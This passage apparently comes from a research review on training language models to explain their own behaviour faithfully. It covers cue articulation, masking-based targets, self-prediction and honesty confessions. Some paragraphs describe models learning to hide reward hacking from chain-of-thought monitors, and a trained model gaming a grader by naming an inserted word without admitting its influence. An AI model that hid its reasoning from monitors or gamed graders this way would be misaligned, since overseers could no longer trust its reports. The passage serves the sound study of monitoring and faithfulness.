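The G-mean is zero if the model always credits the cue or never does. Training raised gpt-oss-120b's G-mean by 31 to 48 percentage points across four datasets. On one of them, the share of influenced answers it detected rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Instructions helped much less. Describing the test to Qwen3-235B raised its G-mean by about 11 points, while training raised it by about 36.

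Researchers disagree about rewarding the chain of thought directly, because people also read it to catch misbehaviour. Turpin and colleagues warn against penalising a model when a monitor finds bad intentions in its chain of thought. They cite evidence from Baker and colleagues that, under enough of this pressure, models learn to hide their reward hacking instead of stopping it. Hase and Potts reward admissions rather than punishing them, which removes that incentive to hide, but their method still shapes the text that monitors rely on.

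### Rewarding a match between influence and mention

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* rewards only the explanation that follows the answer. The researchers insert a single word or someone's opinion, such as "My teacher believes the answer is B", and check whether the answer changes. The explanation gets a reward of 1 if it mentions an insertion that changed the answer or doesn't mention one that left the answer unchanged, and 0 otherwise. Half of the training insertions changed the answer, so a model that always mentions them scores no higher than one that never does.

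The table gives the Phi-CCT, the correlation between influence and mention, before and after training.

| Model and type of insertion | New questions from the training datasets | Unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, words | 0.05 → 0.54 | −0.07 → 0.07 |
| Qwen3-8B, words | 0.21 → 0.40 | 0.07 → 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, opinions | 0.04 → 0.66 | 0.01 → 0.25 |
| Qwen3-8B, opinions | 0.06 → 0.61 | 0.05 → 0.69 |

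On unseen datasets, the scores for inserted words stayed close to zero. The gains for opinions carried over better, perhaps because the same few sentence templates appear in every dataset.

In the researchers' table of results, Llama trained only on inserted words scored 0.057 on opinions, compared with 0.038 before training. The researchers report this score as 0.178. They claim it shows some transfer between the two types and take it as a sign that the model had learned a general rule about disclosing influences. But the table gives 0.178 for a model trained on opinions and tested on words.

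In a separate experiment, researchers trained models to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. On inserted words, the correlation between Qwen3-8B's yes-or-no reports and the truth rose from 0.24 to 0.55. But when asked for an explanation, models trained this way often failed to disclose the word's influence and wrote that it had made no difference.

### Targets from masking words

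Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, didn't plant anything. They masked each word of a text in turn and measured how far this lowered the probability of the model's answer:

**influence of a word = P(answer | full text) − P(answer | text with the word masked)**

The word with the largest influence became the target explanation. For "I hate waking up early", which the model labels negative, the target might be "hate". The researchers also trained models on two other explanation formats. In one, the model masks the important word, and in the other, it rewrites the sentence to reverse the answer. They tested two Llama-2-based models on three classification tasks. They counted an explanation as faithful if editing the text as the explanation indicated changed the model's answer.

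Scores rose in 15 of the 18 combinations of model, task and format, but stayed low. When classifying sentiment as positive or negative, the smaller model named a word whose masking changed its answer 12% of the time before training and 30% after. Masking the most influential word, which the model was trained to name, changed the answer only 34% of the time, because often no single word decides it. With two labels, if masking any single word would change the answer, masking the most influential one will too, so 34% is roughly the highest possible score, and the trained model came close to it.

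The improvement may not come from self-knowledge. On the sentiment task, the faithful explanations most often named words such as "not", "good" and "hate", which anyone might pick without knowing how the model works. The researchers didn't train a different model on the same targets to check this.

### Predicting how an answer would change

Li and colleagues added a hint to each question and trained Qwen3-8B to predict whether removing the hint would change its own answer, and to what. The trained model predicted both correctly 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for Llama 3.1 8B trained on the same examples of Qwen's behaviour, and 8.9% for Qwen without this training. Qwen also predicted the effects of activation patching more accurately than Llama did (64.0% versus 54.1%).

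In a third task, models described what kinds of text activate a given feature inside Llama 3.1 8B. Two closely related models did as well as Llama 3.1 8B itself. This fits the objection by Song and colleagues that an apparent advantage in self-knowledge may come from similarity between models.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, concludes that this kind of training refines a hidden ability rather than creating one, partly because researchers usually start with a copy of the model they want to explain. Models learn to explain themselves easily, which fits that view, but starting from a similar model could make learning easier even if it had no such ability before training.

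Li and colleagues kept the explained model fixed, so the trained Qwen described an earlier version of itself. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters. They trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its original behaviour while penalising it for answering differently than before. Its answers still drifted somewhat, so some of those explanations no longer applied.

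When the old and new behaviour required different explanations, the model's explanation matched its new behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgments and 63% for refusals. Without the penalty, its answers changed more, and its explanations fitted the original model better than the current one.

To find out how accurate the training explanations need to be, the researchers kept updating them to match the model's current behaviour and deliberately made some wrong. The effect appeared when at least 70% were correct and disappeared at 60%. This threshold isn't general, because explanations taken entirely from Llama also produced the effect, even though they agreed with Qwen's on only 53% of examples. Accuracy did fall, from 88% to 69%. Random errors may do more damage than another model's consistent ones.

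Guo and colleagues also trained the model to answer invented nonsense questions, but gave it no explanations for them. It correctly predicted the effect of removing a hint from these questions 90.5% of the time, while a version that had never seen them did no better than chance. Copying activations between prompts also made answers and explanations change together, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained without the penalty. So the model seems to reuse the computation that produces its answer when it predicts how that answer would change. But the question always named the hint, so these results don't show that the model would mention it without being asked.

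### Training without correct explanations

In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) reward a model when its reports match its behavior, so the training does not require correct explanations. They first trained a model to produce flips of 100 named coins, each with its own bias, and then rewarded it for stating biases that fitted its own flips. If a coin landed heads in 70% of the model's flips, stating 70% earned the highest reward.

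For ten coins left out of this second stage, the R² between stated and actual biases rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match. Training on the true biases did no better, at 0.62. In a second experiment, a model described how it handles requests for content such as hate speech. After it was trained, another model given its descriptions predicted its refusals correctly 92% of the time, up from 36%.

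A model can also satisfy such a reward by changing its behaviour to match what it says. Pres and colleagues account for this by choosing whether to train the model's reports or its behaviour. When they trained behaviour to match the stated rules, the model's failure rate on a test of harmful requests fell from 15.0% to 0.5%. This made the model safer without making its reports of existing behaviour more accurate.

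Another proposal, from Joglekar and colleagues' *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), is to ask the model for a separate honesty report after it answers. If the report's grade doesn't affect the answer's grade, the model isn't penalized for admitting to a shortcut. However, the grader still has to determine whether the report is true, so this method also needs correct targets.

### Learning what the grader looks for

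A trained model might learn to produce whatever the grader counts as a mention, without learning what influenced it. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* includes an example of how this could happen. Remy is in a hurry to give directions, and the model has to choose what Remy will want to do next. Inserting the word "tutorially" into one option changed the model's answer to making sure the directions were accurate. The trained model explained that Remy would want to be concise, "without worrying" about accuracy or a "tutorially fashion". This explanation contradicted the model's answer and gave no indication that the word mattered, but it earned full reward because it contained the word.

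The researchers also checked for two cruder ways of gaming the reward: copying from the prompt and shortening explanations. Copying did not increase, but explanations became shorter, especially when they mentioned no influence, which reduces the risk of a false mention. The researchers took the influence labels from the model before training and didn't measure how much its answers changed during training, so some rewards may have gone to explanations that fit the original model but not the trained one.

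The evidence from cue training is more reassuring. Before the flawed reward was introduced, the model that Turpin and colleagues trained was correct in 97% of the cases where an unfamiliar cue had no effect, in that it didn't say the cue had influenced it. When there was no cue, it sometimes wrote that it was biased towards the first options. This could be a habit learned from training or a true report that the order of the options affected its answers, and the researchers couldn't tell which.

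Training can also change how much cues influence the model. Hase and Potts gave extra weight to cases where the chain of thought corrected a wrong prediction. These corrections mostly happen when a cue has changed the answer, so too much weight could make the model follow cues more often. They chose a weight that kept the rate of cue-following roughly constant in their larger models.

### What carries over to new cases

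| Study | What was new in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Turpin and colleagues | Kinds of cue | Articulation rate rose from 8% to 43% |
| Hase and Potts | Kinds of cue | Qwen3-235B's G-mean rose from 35% to 70% |
| Hase and Potts | Datasets | gpt-oss-20b's G-mean rose by 28 to 47 points |
| Doi and colleagues | Classification tasks | Reliable gains only when the model listed words |
| Doi and colleagues | Explanation formats | Gains in many combinations, including from listing words to rewriting sentences |

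Like the training cues, most of the unfamiliar cues pointed to an answer. Hase and Potts had little success training models on cues that argue against an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. Qwen3-235B learned the training examples perfectly, but its G-mean on new questions with the same cues rose only from 53% to 57%.

Cue training also has fewer cases to learn from as models stop following cues. Mayne and colleagues suggest instead rewarding explanations that help others predict how the model behaves in ordinary related cases. Hase and Potts tried a version of this with questions written by a language model. Prediction accuracy rose by about 2 points on logical inference questions but didn't rise on general exam questions. On two other datasets, it rose because the model's answers became easier to predict, not because its reasoning became more informative. Training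 on cues didn't help with these questions either.

One reason may be that the model can't tell which factor it will have to explain. Hase and Potts tested this by leaving the cue out of the question the model explained and adding it only to the question whose answer the second model had to predict. The trained model guessed which cue would be added, so its chain of thought might discuss a comment in the answer key when the actual cue was a professor's opinion.
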